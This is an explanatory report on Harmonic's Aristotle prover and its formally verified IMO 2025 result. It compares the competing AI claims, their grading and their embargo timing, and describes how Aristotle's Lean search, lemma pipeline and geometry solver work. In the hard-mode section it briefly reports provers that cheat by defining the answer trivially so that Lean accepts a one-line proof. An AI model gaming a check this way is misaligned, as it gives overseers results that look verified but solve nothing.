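# Harmonic's Aristotle and its formally verified gold-medal result on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

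## What Harmonic announced, and how the 2025 gold claims compare

Harmonic, a startup in Palo Alto, California, develops Aristotle, an AI system that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check. On 28 July 2025 the company announced in a livestream that Aristotle had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, and that this amounted to a gold-medal performance. Alongside its post *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, Harmonic released the full proofs on the code-sharing site GitHub and stressed that they had needed no human checking because software had verified them. The same day it began rolling out a beta iPhone app that shows answers in English next to the code that verifies them.

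Three other companies had already published results on the same six problems, and two of them had claimed gold. Their scores were similar to Harmonic's, but the companies achieved them under quite different conditions.

Tudor Achim, the chief executive, and Vlad Tenev, who also heads the share-trading firm Robinhood, founded Harmonic in 2023. Their stated aim is "mathematical superintelligence". Harmonic defined this in its press release of 28 July as artificial intelligence that is rooted in mathematics, guarantees accuracy and eliminates hallucinations, the fluent false statements that language models tend to produce. It also used the phrase in a bolder sense, to mean a model that solves mathematical problems at a level far beyond human ability. An Olympiad result is some evidence of reliability but hardly any evidence of superhuman ability, since 67 teenagers reached the gold cutoff that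 same month. Investors put $100 million into the company in July 2025, at a valuation of nearly $900 million, after investing $75 million in September 2024.

### The contest, its marking and the cutoff

The IMO began in 1959. Each country sends a team of up to six students who have not yet entered university, and 641 contestants from 112 countries took part in 2025, according to Zira Daily. They sat two papers of four and a half hours, each with three problems drawn from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Contestants have to write out proofs, and an answer without one earns little.

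The IMO calls its marking process coordination. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025), an account by one of the markers, outlines how it works. Before the exam, a marking scheme for each problem sets how many points the usual kinds of partial progress are worth. Afterwards, the leaders of each national team go through their own students' scripts and settle the marks with coordinators the host country supplies. Joseph Myers, a coordinator in 2025 and a former medalist, wrote in Jiang's thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025), on the Lean community's public forum, that leaders are good at asking for points for anything that vaguely resembles the scheme, and coordinators are good at refusing them.

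The gold cutoff was 35 points in 2025, up from 29 in 2024. Thirty-five points is exactly five complete solutions, and none of the companies that announced a result in July 2025 had a solution to Problem 6. With no points on that problem, losing a single point on the other five would mean silver, so it is important to know who graded the solutions.

### Informal and formal proof

Contestants write informal proofs, in ordinary mathematical prose, and a trained reader has to follow them line by line. Readers can miss a gap. For a formal proof the author uses a language whose rules are strict enough that a computer can check every inference. Lean is such a language (the current version is Lean 4). In Lean, the claim that two even integers have an even sum takes three lines:

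```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  exact ha.add hb
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces two integers, a and b, then the assumptions that each is even (labeled ha and hb), and gives the conclusion after the last colon. The final line is the proof, which applies a single theorem from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and proved results. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks the proof against the statement and rejects it if any step doesn't follow.

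Formal proofs are much simpler to mark. As Myers pointed out before the contest, a formal attempt can simply score 0 or 7, provided that the formal statement is correct. The kernel checks a proof only against the Lean statement, so if someone mistranslates the problem, a valid proof of the wrong statement will pass.

According to the Harmonic Team's technical report, *Aristotle* (2025), Harmonic counted a problem as solved only when the system had produced a complete Lean proof. The exception was geometry, which a separate solver handled outside Lean, also with a machine check.

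### Five results under five sets of conditions

The table compares Aristotle with the three other results of July 2025 and the 2024 result they all had to beat. "Not disclosed" marks details that a company left out of its account.

| System | Problems solved | Score | Who graded | Input and output | Time used | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 4 of 6 (IMO 2024) | 28, silver | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers | Problems that experts translated into formal languages; formal proofs | Two to three days | July 2024 |
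| Experimental reasoning model (OpenAI) | 5 of 6 | 35, by OpenAI's account | Three former IMO medalists | English; English | Two sessions of 4.5 hours; computing power not disclosed | 19 July 2025 |
| Gemini Deep Think, advanced version (Google DeepMind) | 5 of 6 | 35, which the IMO president confirmed | IMO coordinators | English; English | Within the 4.5-hour limit; computing power not disclosed | 21 July 2025 |
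| Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | 4 of 6 by the deadline, 5 after further search | 30, silver | The IMO certified the score | Problems that experts translated into Lean; Lean proofs (geometry separate) | Three days, then four more for Problem 1; computing power not disclosed | 23 July 2025 |
| Aristotle (Harmonic) | 5 of 6 | No official score; 35 if every proof earns 7 | No human grader; machine check | Problems that Harmonic translated into Lean; Lean proofs (geometry separate) | Not disclosed; computing power not disclosed | 28 July 2025 |

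The 2024 result is the baseline for the 2025 claims. Scientific American reported that Gowers, a mathematician and past gold medalist, and Myers graded the solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' and gave them 28 points, one short of gold. Google DeepMind's Thang Luong and Edward Lockhart later wrote in their post on the 2025 result that experts had had to translate the 2024 problems into formal languages and translate the proofs back, and that the computation had taken two to three days.

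OpenAI's model did not use a formal language. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, whose post *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces, wrote that the model worked under the contestants' rules, reading the official problems and answering in prose over two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. The grading is the weak point of OpenAI's claim. OpenAI had three former medalists mark each proof independently, and Myers doubted that any of the contest's 91 coordinators took part. But OpenAI did publish the proofs. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* calls their style weird and explains that coordinators can quickly grade a clean proof along expected lines, but have to work through a messy or non-standard one to decide whether it is valid.

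Google DeepMind has the best-attested score of the four. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirms the 35 points and calls the solutions clear and precise. A volunteer grader, in *IMO 2025* (2025), called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", arguing that consulting a few individual coordinators is very different from submitting work through channels that the whole body of officials endorses. The objection to the procedure is fair, but it does little to undermine the score, which the president confirmed. A more important caveat, from DeepMind itself, is that the IMO confirmed that the answers were complete and correct but did not review the system or process behind them. Luong and Lockhart also disclose that the model had access to a curated set of good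 solutions to other problems, and that its instructions included general hints on how to approach IMO problems.

The largest gap in the published information about Aristotle is its running time. The *Aristotle* report describes a model of more than 200 billion parameters and many copies of the reasoning process running in parallel, but neither its main text nor its appendices give a figure for hours or days. On 31 July, in Meiburg's thread *Harmonic* (2025) on the Lean forum, the mathematician Emily Riehl asked how long the whole process had taken, first for the component that proposed the answers and then for the proofs. The archived thread has no reply to her. Achim had posted a long answer to other questions two days before, and he came back a week later to respond to someone who asked when the app would leave beta.

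Contestants sat the papers on 15 and 16 July, so Aristotle had less than two weeks to work on the problems. On 20 July Harmonic wrote publicly about holding back "our results", which suggests that much of the work was done by then, though the company could have kept the search running afterwards.

### Was Seed-Prover silver or gold?

The system most like Aristotle is Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance. Both write proofs in Lean, build them from lemmas (smaller results used to prove the main one) and use a separate engine for geometry. Accounts of Seed-Prover's result conflict. ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's research group, announced an IMO-certified score of 30 points, enough for silver, after three days of work. The system earned full marks on Problems 2 to 5, 2 points on Problem 1 and none on Problem 6. For Problem 1, it had found a correct construction in time but not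 a complete proof. After another four days of search, it found a complete proof of 4,000 lines of Lean.

Harmonic's report, however, credits Seed-Prover with a gold-medal score. ByteDance's paper may have encouraged this. The abstract of ByteDance Seed AI4Math's *Seed-Prover* (2025) states without qualification that the system proved five of the six problems. The body of the paper explains that IMO submissions were due by 18 July and that the proof of Problem 1 came after the deadline. Its results table lists four of six, with five "post-competition". ByteDance has since kept to the lower claim. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025), from that December, still describes the July result as silver and reports that a later version proved the same five problems within 16.5 hours.

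So calling Seed-Prover's result "gold" is wrong for what the IMO certified and defensible only if the deadline is ignored. If late proofs count, Seed-Prover and Aristotle both solved five problems. Seed-Prover had solved four by the 18 July deadline, and Harmonic has published nothing that would let an outsider work out how many Aristotle had finished by then.

### Who announced when, and what the IMO had asked

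OpenAI announced first, on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* places OpenAI's post right after the ceremony and before the party. The volunteer grader, without naming the company, said the announcement came less than an hour after the students received their medals. Google DeepMind announced on Monday 21 July, ByteDance on 23 July and Harmonic on 28 July.

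Harmonic gave the most specific first-hand account of what the IMO wanted. In a post of 20 July, quoted in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, the company wrote that the IMO Board had asked it and the other leading AI companies that took part to hold their results until 28 July. Myers spoke at the closing party with Ria van Huffel, the IMO's Secretary General, who was happy for him to report the general sense of the jury and coordinators that it was "rude and inappropriate" to announce AI results so close to the event. The coordinators thought companies should wait at least a week after the ceremony. Myers added that he did not speak for the Board. A Ukrainian news site, dev.ua, reported a much shorter embargo, only until the Monday on which DeepMind published. Harmonic's date looks more reliable because the company received the request itself and the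 date is consistent with the wait the coordinators wanted.

OpenAI's account is different. Its researcher Noam Brown wrote that the company had not been in touch with the IMO, but that he had told one organizer about the post in advance. The organizer asked him to wait until the closing ceremony was over, which OpenAI did. But in another post, which a participant quotes in Thaman's thread *gdm claims gold medal* (2025), Brown recalled that the IMO had offered OpenAI Lean versions of the problems months earlier, and that OpenAI had declined because it had no plans to use Lean. So there had been some contact, though apparently no agreement. Myers also believed that OpenAI was not among the companies that had agreed to cooperate on testing. On this evidence OpenAI broke no promise, though it fell well short of what the other organizers expected.

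After that, the embargo no longer held. According to the same news report, DeepMind had prepared its announcement for the agreed date and brought it forward. ByteDance cleared its score with the IMO committee before publishing, but it did not wait for the 28th either. Harmonic did wait, and Myers thanked it in Meiburg's thread for "waiting a reasonable time after the IMO". He wanted companies to wait partly because much of the IMO community is travelling home in the days after the contest, when journalists can't reach them for comment. He had predicted the problem on the forum in June.

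The AI companies' conduct around the IMO drew criticism. The volunteer grader recalled that at the dinner after the ceremony, employees of a second AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark solutions on the spot. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, called OpenAI's haste "quite distasteful" in Asher's thread *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025). The informatics Olympiad's *IC 2025 Jul minutes* (2025) record a committee member's warning about the "immense backlash" at the IMO over the companies' part in it. This dispute over manners has no effect on whether a proof is right, but it did mean that the people best qualified to judge OpenAI's prose proofs were hard to reach when the headlines appeared, whereas anyone with a computer can run a Lean proof.

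### Why the scores do not make a ranking

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and another past gold medalist, declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methodology the company had not disclosed before the competition. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* summarizes his argument as being that what AI can do depends on how it is tested. On Mastodon, he gave the example of a team of students who get several days for the exam, may use computers and confer, and have a team leader who rewrites the questions in a handier form. The leader submits only the best of their attempts, or quietly withdraws the team if none is any good. The same students who would have missed bronze in the exam hall might win gold this way. Because a score depends on the rules as well as the contestant, scores earned under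 different rules can't be compared on a common scale.

Nearly every item on that list applies to at least one entry in the table. AlphaProof and Seed-Prover had days to work on the problems, and experts rewrote the problems for them and for Aristotle. OpenAI's model worked without tools, while Aristotle had Lean, and a language model with access to programming tools proposed candidate answers before the proof search began. Any quiet withdrawals would leave no trace. Buzzard had worried about this in June, noting that nobody knew which companies would try the problems and keep silent about a poor result.

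The comparison of Aristotle with Gemini Deep Think is the weakest. Aristotle had hand-translated problems and an unknown amount of time. Gemini Deep Think read the official English text and finished within the time limit, but its proofs had to convince human markers. Either could be called the harder test, and there is no standard way to weigh these differences against each other.

The table credits Aristotle with five problems and Seed-Prover with four, but this doesn't show that Aristotle did better, because its running time is missing. If Aristotle needed two days, it was clearly the faster prover on these problems; if it needed ten, it was no better than Seed-Prover, which had its fifth proof after about a week. The two teams also wrote their own Lean versions of the problems. Myers had called for a common version, and he believed the IMO was ready to supply one until it heard that the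 companies wanted the problems only in English. Achim said there were no official Lean statements because there had been no official AI competition. Buzzard had pointed out before the contest that a team writing its own translations can try several in private until it finds one on which its system makes progress. There is no sign that Harmonic or ByteDance did so, but the conditions did not exclude it.

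Comparing the 2025 results with those from 2024 is also difficult, because the problems change in content and difficulty each year, and the 2025 exam was poor at distinguishing between strong systems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems OpenAI's and Google's models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. On such an exam, a system that barely solves the first five problems scores the same 35 points as one that solves them easily.

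Only the correctness of the proofs, among the things compared in the table, does not depend on the conditions. Dolinar said in the IMO's closing-day statement that the organization could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used, whether people had helped or whether the results were reproducible, but that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI model produced it. Aristotle's claim to correctness rests on the machine check and on how faithfully Harmonic's staff translated the problems, not on a panel of markers.

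## How Aristotle produces a proof

Aristotle has three parts: a language-model pipeline that plans a proof in ordinary prose and divides it into lemmas, a program that searches for Lean proofs one step at a time, and a separate solver for geometry. Harmonic described them in an October 2025 technical report. The pipeline and the search program worked together on Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5 of the 2025 contest. Problem 4 is the most useful example because its proof began with a mistake.

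The problem concerns an infinite sequence of positive integers, each with at least three proper divisors (divisors other than the number itself). Each term after the first is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before it. Contestants have to find all possible first terms. Starting from 6 works because 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the sequence repeats forever. Starting from 20 fails because 10 + 5 + 4 = 19, and the only proper divisor of 19 is 1.

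### From the problem to a list of lemmas

Harmonic's staff translated the problem into Lean by hand and included the answer, which a separate language model had proposed. According to the *Aristotle* report, people did no other formalization. From there a language model works through four steps:

1. It writes an informal proof of the theorem.
2. It rearranges that proof into a sequence of lemmas that build on each other, each with a very short proof.
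3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean, without their proofs.
4. It runs the translations through Lean, reads the error messages and makes corrections.

The model gets several chances to review and edit its output within each step. Harmonic still calls the process noisy, because the informal proof typically has gaps and some of the lemma statements remain wrong after the corrections. Lean's error messages catch malformed statements, but not well-formed ones that mean the wrong thing. A wrong lemma wastes time but can't make the result incorrect, because the finished proof must establish the hand-translated statement and the kernel checks every lemma it uses.

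One of the informal drafts behind the final proof of Problem 4 had a gap of this kind. For a case in which one term is smaller than the term before, the draft states that the sequence "becomes strictly decreasing" and must therefore end up constant. Both steps are wrong. A single drop doesn't force any more drops, as the sequence 9, 7, 8 shows, and a sequence that drops at every step can't become constant. In the positive integers, it can't even go on forever. An infinite sequence of positive integers does have to become constant if it is weakly decreasing, meaning that its terms may fall or repeat but never rise. The draft used "decreasing" for all of these cases.

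Lean has no such loose word. A lemma about the strict kind might look like this (an illustration, not taken from Harmonic's files):

```
lemma no_endless_descent (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (h : ∀ n, a (n + 1) < a n) : False := by
  sorry
```

The assumption `h` is that every term is smaller than the one before. The conclusion, `False`, means that no such sequence exists, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Applying this lemma requires proving `h` for every n, a step the draft had skipped.

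Aristotle repaired the error while formalizing the draft. It kept the draft's main ideas and filled in the missing logic, though Harmonic doesn't identify which step made the repair. The English comments in the final Lean code follow the corrected argument, so they also give the reader a sound informal proof. The repair is good evidence that formalization can correct a flawed draft, but not evidence of mathematical originality, since Harmonic writes that there is essentially only one argument for this problem.

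### Searching one step at a time

The search program takes a block of Lean code and tries to replace every `sorry` with a proof. It attempts the lemmas first and then the main theorem, with the proved lemmas available.

A state is a position partway through a proof, usually consisting of one goal and the variables and assumptions in force. An action is a piece of Lean text containing one or more tactics and sometimes comments. The policy is a large language model that proposes actions based on the state, the earlier steps and, if there is one, an informal proof. Lean then runs the actions. In theory the model doesn't need the earlier steps, because the Lean state already contains everything relevant, but Harmonic found that including them kept the model from looping.

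Some actions leave more than one goal. A proof by cases, for instance, leaves one goal for each case. The program normally turns these goals into separate states, but it keeps them together when they contain a value that the proof has yet to fix, because a value that lets one goal be proved might make another impossible to prove.

Aristotle's search has an AND/OR structure. Proving a state takes only one successful action, but an action succeeds only if every state it produces is proved.

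Different sequences of proof steps often lead to the same state. For example, simplifying two assumptions usually gives the same result in either order. Aristotle treats two states as one if their goals, assumptions and variable names match, which turns the search tree into a graph. Work on a state then counts for every sequence of steps that reaches it. Merging states isn't perfectly safe, because a few tactics can behave differently in states that look identical, but Harmonic reports that it can work around this in practice.

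This kind of search existed before Harmonic used it. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces it from early reinforcement learning in Lean through HyperTree Proof Search, which introduced the branching structure, to Google DeepMind's AlphaProof.

### Where the search spends its effort

There are far too many positions to explore them all. Aristotle uses a form of Monte Carlo search, the method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. The program repeatedly follows a route from the starting state to an unexplored position, estimates how promising that position is, and passes the estimate back along the route. At each state it has to choose which action to follow. The standard rule is PUCT (Predictor Upper Confidence bound applied to Trees), which picks the action with the highest score:

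```
score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))
```

Q(s, a) is the current estimate of how good action a is in state s, and P(s, a) is the policy's prior preference for it. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a in s, N(s) is the total for all actions from s, and c sets the weight of exploration.

For example, suppose c = 1 and the policy gives two actions equal probability, so P is 0.5 for both. The search has tried the first action eight times, with an estimated value of 0.6, and the second only once, with an estimate of 0.4. The first scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 3/9, or about 0.77, and the second scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 3/2 = 1.15. The search therefore tries the second action next, despite its lower estimate, because it has hardly been tested. Each further visit to that action reduces its bonus.

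Harmonic says it uses "a variant" of this formula but discloses only one detail, which is that P is the share of sampled actions that amount to the same step. If P were the probability the model assigns to the text of an action, a step that can be written in many ways would have its probability split among them.

The undisclosed details could matter a good deal. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the full formula for AlphaProof's bonus. The formula raises the prior to the power 1/τ, and the paper's supplement lists τ as 200. A tactic with a prior of 1% then gets a weight of about 0.98, while one with a prior of 100% gets a weight of 1. AlphaProof's bonus therefore barely depends on the priors its network assigns to the tactics it has sampled. It is unknown whether the same is true of Aristotle's.

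When an action leaves several states, Aristotle reverses the preference and tries the hardest first. Suppose, for illustration, that an action leaves two goals with estimated chances of 0.9 and 0.3 of being proved, and that an attempt at either takes the same effort. If the search starts with the harder goal, it needs a second attempt only 30% of the time, for an average of 1.3 attempts. Starting with the easier goal takes 1.9 on average, because the search often proves that goal and then fails on the harder one, which makes the first proof useless. The actual rule subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimate before comparing them, so a goal that looks easy can still come first if the search has barely examined it.

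The search can also try to disprove a goal. For each state with a single goal, the program adds a move to the goal's logical negation. If the search proves the negation, the goal is false, and the search can abandon every route that depends on it. This is especially useful because Aristotle writes its own lemmas, some of which will be false. When Harmonic tried Aristotle on a Lean version of a real analysis textbook by Terence Tao, it disproved four exercises. One required a strict inequality that reduced to 0 < 0 at a single point.

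### When lemmas remain unproved

If the search doesn't find a proof of the main theorem, the language model gets back its list of lemmas, each marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved lemmas, adds new ones, translates the new ones into Lean and corrects them as before. Then the search starts again.

According to Harmonic, an attempt usually fails either because the strategy is unworkable or because the strategy is sound but its steps are too large for the search to prove. An "unproved" mark doesn't show which is the case, so Harmonic instructs the model to consider both.

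Once the search finds a complete proof, the program tidies it, removes unnecessary steps and rechecks the whole file in Lean. The proofs are still long. In Meiburg's thread on the Lean forum, Justin Asher put the proof of Problem 1 at 96,000 characters, about twice the length of the longest earlier Olympiad solution he could find in a collection of Lean proofs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Aristotle. Joseph Myers, who wrote the two longest solutions in that collection, replied that they had been shortened during review and that he had moved generally useful lemmas into Mathlib.

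Aristotle's proof of Problem 1, which is about lines through grid points in a triangle, also uses an unusual method. Human solutions typically use the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious in a picture but awkward to state and prove in Lean. Aristotle instead uses a more algebraic argument about derangements, which are rearrangements that leave nothing in its original place. For Problem 5, about a two-player game, the system first proved one lemma with calculus and later replaced that proof with a more direct one.

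### Training, before and during the Olympiad

Harmonic began with a pretrained language model and improved it by expert iteration. In each round, the search ran on a large collection of problems, the model trained on the proofs it found, and the improved model guided the next round. The collection was too large to formalize by hand, so Harmonic built an autoformalization system. Harmonic also filtered out trivial proofs. When a problem came with an informal proof, a judge model screened out formal proofs that departed from it.

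One model serves as both the policy and the value function, which estimates how promising a state is. It learns the policy from the steps of successful proofs, and the value function from states inside those proofs and nearby states that the search disproved or failed to prove after considerable effort. Harmonic also gives the model intermediate goals as separate problems, so one long proof supplies many training examples.

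The model writes out its reasoning in prose before each action, at greater length for goals it predicts will need more. Its input at later steps leaves out this reasoning but includes the comments it wrote in the code. Harmonic forced the model to write comments early in training and found that it later kept writing them without being forced. The company takes this as confirmation that the comments help. The evidence seems to me too weak for that conclusion, because training may preserve a harmless habit. Harmonic could test the claim by training a model without comments and comparing the two.

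For the Olympiad, Harmonic added test-time training. The system attempts the main problem and its many lemmas, and if the problem remains unsolved, the model trains on records of those attempts before trying again. What it learns from a lemma in one draft can help it with a lemma in another. Before the contest, Harmonic found that this method solved difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same search budget. Using the same budget makes the comparison fairer, but the company doesn't report how many problems it tested or whether the budget includes retraining.

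Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof, which uses a related method, solved 43.7% of past Olympiad problems outside geometry with search alone and 58.3% after training on variants of each problem. Per problem, the search used 12 hours of TPU time (TPUs are Google's AI chips) and the training used 500 days, a thousand times as much, so the gain can't be credited to learning alone.

Harmonic also scaled up the Olympiad run by using a model with more than 200 billion parameters for the search, running many copies of the lemma pipeline in parallel to get a wide range of informal proofs, and repeating the cycle of feedback and revision several times within individual copies.

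### The geometry solver

Aristotle handled Problem 2, a plane geometry problem, outside Lean. DeepMind had made the same choice in 2024 because Mathlib lacked so much of Olympiad geometry that many problems were impractical even to state.

Harmonic's solver builds on DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. According to *Newclid* (2024), AlphaGeometry has a formal language for geometry problems and a Python reasoning engine called DDAR (deductive database and algebraic reasoning). The deductive half applies rules such as "a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides." The algebraic half writes known facts as linear equations and uses Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such systems, to test whether a new fact follows from them. It can also handle equations between products of lengths, because logarithms turn products into sums.

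Yuclid is Harmonic's version of the engine, written in C++ and up to 500 times faster than the original. Much of the speed comes from checking a numerical drawing of the figure to find which rules could apply before deducing anything, and from updating the system of equations as new facts arrive instead of solving it again from the beginning. Harmonic also added equations in squared lengths, which make Pythagoras' theorem easy to express. These equations can also express that two lines are perpendicular, because AB is perpendicular to CD exactly when AC² + BD² = AD² + BC².

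On a benchmark of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, Yuclid solves 17 without adding any points to the figure and runs out of deductions on the rest. This takes about 0.4 seconds on one processor core when the drawings are already provided. Many of the remaining problems need an auxiliary construction, such as an extra midpoint, that deduction alone can't supply. For these, an AI model trained on synthetic problems suggests points to add and Yuclid tries again, according to Harmonic's *Introducing Yuclid+Newclid 3.0*. Yuclid and an updated Newclid together solved Problem 2, though it is open to dispute whether their machine check counts as a formal proof.

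### Two other ways to build a prover

ByteDance's Seed-Prover also uses lemmas and Lean feedback, but its model writes a whole proof at once. Lean compiles the proof, and the model revises it in response to the errors. *Seed-Prover* reports that one problem from 2022 took 8,192 independent attempts without revision, but at most the equivalent of 256 with it.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover needed its most compute-intensive setting for Problem 4. In that setting, it starts by generating thousands of conjectures about the problem, without a plan for the full proof. It tries to prove or disprove each one and uses the best of the proved ones as lemmas. Aristotle instead starts from a complete informal proof, which may be flawed, and breaks it into smaller parts. Seed-Prover's approach has an advantage when the model can't write even a rough informal proof.

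ByteDance argues that step-by-step provers interact with Lean in pieces too small for high-level reasoning. This is a fair criticism of a search that uses only the current goal, but it applies less to Aristotle, which gets its high-level plan from the informal proof. Harmonic notes that the lead on other benchmarks had alternated between the two approaches over the previous two years. The Olympiad results don't show which approach is better, because the two systems also differed in their models, training and computing power.

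AlphaProof's search is closer to Aristotle's. It has the same AND/OR structure, takes the hardest goal first and tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. It differs mainly in what guides the search, a 3-billion-parameter network that reads only the Lean state and has no informal proof to follow. To train on a hard problem, AlphaProof practices on hundreds of thousands of variants written by another language model, whereas Aristotle learns from attempts at the problem itself and at its own lemmas.

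### What Harmonic left out

Harmonic's report doesn't give the running time, the total computing power, the number of parallel copies, the number of rounds of revision or the size of the training set. Harmonic claims "favorable scaling properties" in the abstract, but the report has no graph or table of results at different amounts of computing power.

Other developers have published such figures. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 TPU-days and translating problems took about 100,000 more. They also give solve rates for four amounts of compute. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, on a Lean prover's results in an American university contest, lists the time and tokens (units of text a model processes) used on individual problems. The first problem took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens.

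More seriously, Harmonic doesn't report how much each component contributes. It writes that the search alone can prove many Olympiad-level problems and that the lemma pipeline improves on it, but gives no numbers for either. In *From Gold Medals to Guaranteed Reasoning*, a keynote abstract, Achim credits tree search and reinforcement learning and doesn't mention the lemma pipeline. But OpenAI's and Google's models solved the same five problems in prose that month, so it is quite possible that Aristotle's informal model did most of the mathematics and the search mainly filled in short steps. Running the system on the same problems without the informal proofs would test this, but Harmonic has not reported such a run.

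## What the computer check covers, at the Olympiad and in later use

Lean's kernel can verify that a proof proves its formal statement. To conclude that Aristotle solved the Olympiad problems, a reader also has to know whether the formal statements match the problems, how much of the solution they included, and whether the kernel did all of the checking.

### Translating the problems

Harmonic's staff translated each problem into Lean by hand, a task in which even experts make mistakes. Lean assigns values to expressions that mathematicians leave undefined. In the natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 is 0, and so is 1 divided by 0. If the translator overlooks such a case, the formal statement can be false, or true for a trivial reason. In *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, Myers warns of a "high risk of making mistakes" in statements that nobody has tested by formalizing a human solution.

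For *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), Lean experts rechecked two collections of competition problems that other experts had translated into Lean. They repaired about 15 errors among 244 statements in one and about 20 among 149 in the other. One faulty statement came from a 1962 Olympiad problem that asks for every x satisfying an inequality. The Lean version required only a proof that all solutions lie in a certain range, so a prover never had to show that the numbers in that range are solutions. At these error rates, a set of four statements would contain at least one mistake about 22% to 44% of the time.

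It therefore matters that Harmonic published its statements. Nobody in Meiburg's thread reported a mistranslation, but Bhavik Mehta found that the theorems in the statement-only files did not match those in the solution files, and that the project's standard build command did not check any of the solutions. Someone who ran only that command would see it succeed without having verified anything. To judge whether a translation is faithful, a reader should compare the English problem with the theorem in the solution file, because Lean checks that one.

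### Who found the answers

Four of the five problems Aristotle solved require contestants to find an answer before they can prove it. Problem 3 defines a class of "bonza" functions and asks for the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function f and every positive integer n. The answer is 4, and Aristotle's prover received a statement with the 4 already filled in. Lean users call this "easy mode". In "hard mode" the system has to supply the answer as well. The difference looks like this (a simplified illustration, in which `BoundsAllBonza c` stands for the condition on c):

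```
-- Easy mode
theorem p3_easy : IsLeast {c : ℝ | BoundsAllBonza c} 4 := by
  sorry

-- Hard mode
def answer : ℝ := sorry
theorem p3_hard : IsLeast {c : ℝ | BoundsAllBonza c} answer := by
  sorry
```

Achim said in the thread that the language model that proposed the 4 passed on only the final answer, without the reasoning behind it, and that Harmonic had no more to share about how the model worked. The *Aristotle* report mentions "solution candidates" but doesn't state how many there were or how Harmonic chose among them.

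Liu and colleagues tested how much it helps a formal prover to be given the answer. They used PutnamBench, a collection of 660 problems from an American university contest. An open-source language model found the right answer to 86% of the 340 problems that have one, whereas formal provers proved fewer than 10% of the problems in the collection. A Lean prover solved 36 problems when given the model's answers and 43 when given the correct answers from the benchmark. On an easier collection of 244 problems, it solved 201 with the model's answers, 215 with the correct answers, and only 57 when it had to find the answers itself.

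Supplying the answer therefore helps a prover working alone a great deal, but adds little for a system that includes a good language model. Harmonic's system as a whole found its answers, so it is fair to credit it with them. Finding them was probably harder than these averages suggest, since the same model got only 61% of the answers right on problems from IMO shortlists.

Hard mode still requires a human judge. Myers gives the example of finding every exponent n for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The right answer is {1, 2}, but a system could define its answer as "the set of n for which a solution exists", and Lean would accept a one-word proof that this is correct. Liu and colleagues saw provers cheat in much this way.

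### The dispute over native_decide

When a proof depends on a computation, the kernel normally carries it out itself. Some functions use a form of recursion that the kernel can't evaluate. The tactic `native_decide` gets around this by compiling the computation, running it as an ordinary program and accepting the result. This adds an axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, to the three that Lean mathematics normally relies on. A bug in the compiler could then make Lean accept a false theorem.

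Three of Harmonic's published proofs use the tactic. Alex Meiburg, who works at Harmonic, listed every instance:

| Proof | Uses of `native_decide` | What they compute |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 3 | 1 | That 2 divides 8 exactly three times |
| Problem 4, first proof | 4 | One checks that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements; three involve sorting a finite set |
| Problem 4, second proof | 11 | How many times a prime divides a given number |

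People disagreed over whether proofs that use `native_decide` count as formally verified, though nobody doubts that 8 is 2 × 2 × 2. Myers wrote that they don't, because a proof that a person has to partly review has the status of an informal solution, and that `native_decide` belongs only in drafts. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, had reviewed the uses by hand and thought they looked correct, but would also have preferred AI-generated proofs to avoid the tactic. In two of the uses, running the same computation directly triggers an error, after which Lean continues with a default value. Morrison wrote that these results were true but "not reassuring".

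Achim replied that the tactic is very powerful, that Harmonic rarely finds errors in it, and that the company reports those it does find. He added that Harmonic could turn the tactic off "with little reduction in performance".

That last remark weakens his case, because if the tactic is so easy to avoid, Harmonic could have rerun two problems without it and ended the argument. A copy of the thread archived in December 2025 contains no mention of revised proofs, and the company still calls the solutions formally verified in its October report. Myers is right about the label, but Morrison's review makes it very unlikely that the mathematics is wrong.

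Myers raised a similar objection to geometry solvers descended from AlphaGeometry, which use their own language for geometry and rely on a numerical drawing for facts about position, such as which side of a line a point is on. He considers their output informal too, which would include Aristotle's solution to Problem 2. *Euclean* (2026), a study of how to state geometry problems in Lean, makes the related point that such solvers increase the amount of software a reader has to trust, and that this software has been scrutinized far less than Lean.

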